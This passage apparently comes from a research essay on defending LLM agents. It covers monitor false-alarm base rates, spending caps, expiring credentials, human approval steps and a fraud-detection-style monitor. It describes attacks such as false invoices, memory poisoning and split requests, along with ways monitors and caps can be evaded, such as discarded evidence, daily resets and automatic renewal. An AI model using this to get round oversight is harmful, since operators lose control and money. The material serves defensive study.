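The usual reply to the objection is that a monitor should keep the relevant evidence and discard the rest. The monitor in the table's last row does this by having one model select quotes and another score them. Compared with the monitor that read everything, it placed more first flags in the window on split requests and fewer on injections, with almost the same AUC on both. It also needed two model calls for each of the agent's messages instead of one. ShadowMem's notes halved the success rate of tool chaining, but that result is probably based on only 24 attacks.

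Selecting which evidence to keep saves tokens more reliably than it improves detection. It can also cause missed attacks, because the monitor can't use evidence it has thrown away. When Wang and colleagues doubled the penalty for long notes, the attack success rate rose from 8.3% to 20.8%. The same concern applies when an agent spreads harm over separate code changes and the monitor has to track suspicion from one change to the next.

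### One correct flag in 1,050

About half the ordinary split-request runs in the Oxford benchmark were harmful, but harmful runs would be rare on a real service. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 95.6% of harmful runs but wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

A service with a million runs a day would have 100 harmful ones. The monitor would catch about 96 of them and raise 99,990 false alarms, so only about one flag in 1,050 would mark a harmful run. At five minutes per flag, reviewing one day's flags would take more than 1,000 people working eight hours each.

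For half the flags to be right with the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 10 to about one in 10,500. This is the base-rate problem that Axelsson described for network intrusions, and a monitor with an AUC of 0.960 still has it. Pramod and colleagues warn against treating a high AUC as evidence that a monitor is ready for real traffic.

A second check can reduce false alarms. Suppose a more capable model reviews the flagged runs, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms only 1% of the others. That would leave about 86 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, or one correct flag in 13. However, this assumes that the second model is as accurate on runs the first model misjudged as it is on others. If both make the same mistakes, more false alarms will remain.

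### Caps on what an agent can do

An operator can also limit the damage without deciding which runs are harmful. Suppose an agent pays suppliers, and an attacker uses false invoices to steal $200 at a time. If a monitor has an independent 5% chance of catching each payment, the attacker collects an average of 19 payments, or $3,800, before the first alarm. About one attacker in 20 collects at least $11,600. If the payments look completely ordinary, the monitor may never catch any of them.

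A total limit of $2,000 on payments to new suppliers would stop the theft after ten payments, even if nobody had noticed it. The monitor would still have a 40% chance of catching the attacker before then, so the two defences work well together.

Like any cap, the limit has to apply to the right total. A daily reset would let the attacker take $60,000 in 30 days, and separate limits for a company's 50 agents could let them take $2,000 through each.

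**Expiring credentials** limit time instead of money. If an agent's access to the payroll system lasts an hour, an attacker who gets in on Monday can't use the same access on Friday. But if the agent can renew its access automatically, the expiry limits very little. A fast attack can also finish within the hour, and false notes the attacker left in the agent's memory will still be there on Friday.

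**Approval for irreversible steps** lets an agent do reversible work freely, but a person must approve each payment, email to an outsider or permanent file deletion. If a company's agents do 1,000 runs a day with three such steps in each, people must review 3,000 requests. At 20 seconds each, that takes almost 17 hours, and people who approve thousands of harmless requests are likely to stop reading them carefully.

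The person also needs enough information to recognise a harmful step. In the earlier payroll example, a request to approve sending the file to "the archive" would look routine. The approval screen would have to show the real address, and preferably when and how the agent learned it. Notes like ShadowMem's could supply that history. If the user might be the attacker, someone else has to approve the step.

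*A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security* (Yu et al., 2026) proposes a monitor meant to ask for fewer approvals. It tracks measures like those banks use to detect fraud, such as the total risk of the tools used so far, the share of the last three turns that involved a high-risk tool, and whether an email recipient is new. The monitor allows low-risk actions and blocks high-risk ones. For actions in between, it can switch off sensitive tools, ask for confirmation or send the case for a closer check.

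The monitor ran more than nine times as fast as detectors based on language models, and the measurements that combined several turns contributed most to its accuracy. But Yu and colleagues tested it on simulated sessions in which attacks took two to four turns, and they designed some of the measurements around the same patterns as the attacks. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well the monitor would detect unfamiliar attacks or handle long runs.

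Caps also interrupt honest work, but the number of interruptions doesn't depend on how well a monitor recognises attacks. If 1% of honest runs need more than the cap allows, a service with a million runs a day will interrupt about 10,000 of them. That is a tenth of the false alarms in the Oxford calculation, and the reason for each interruption is easy to explain.

Spending limits work because money is easy to count. Capping the loss of a secret is much harder, since one short email can reveal a password. To prevent that, the operator has to keep the password away from the agent, control where the agent can send messages, or rely on a monitor to stop the first email.
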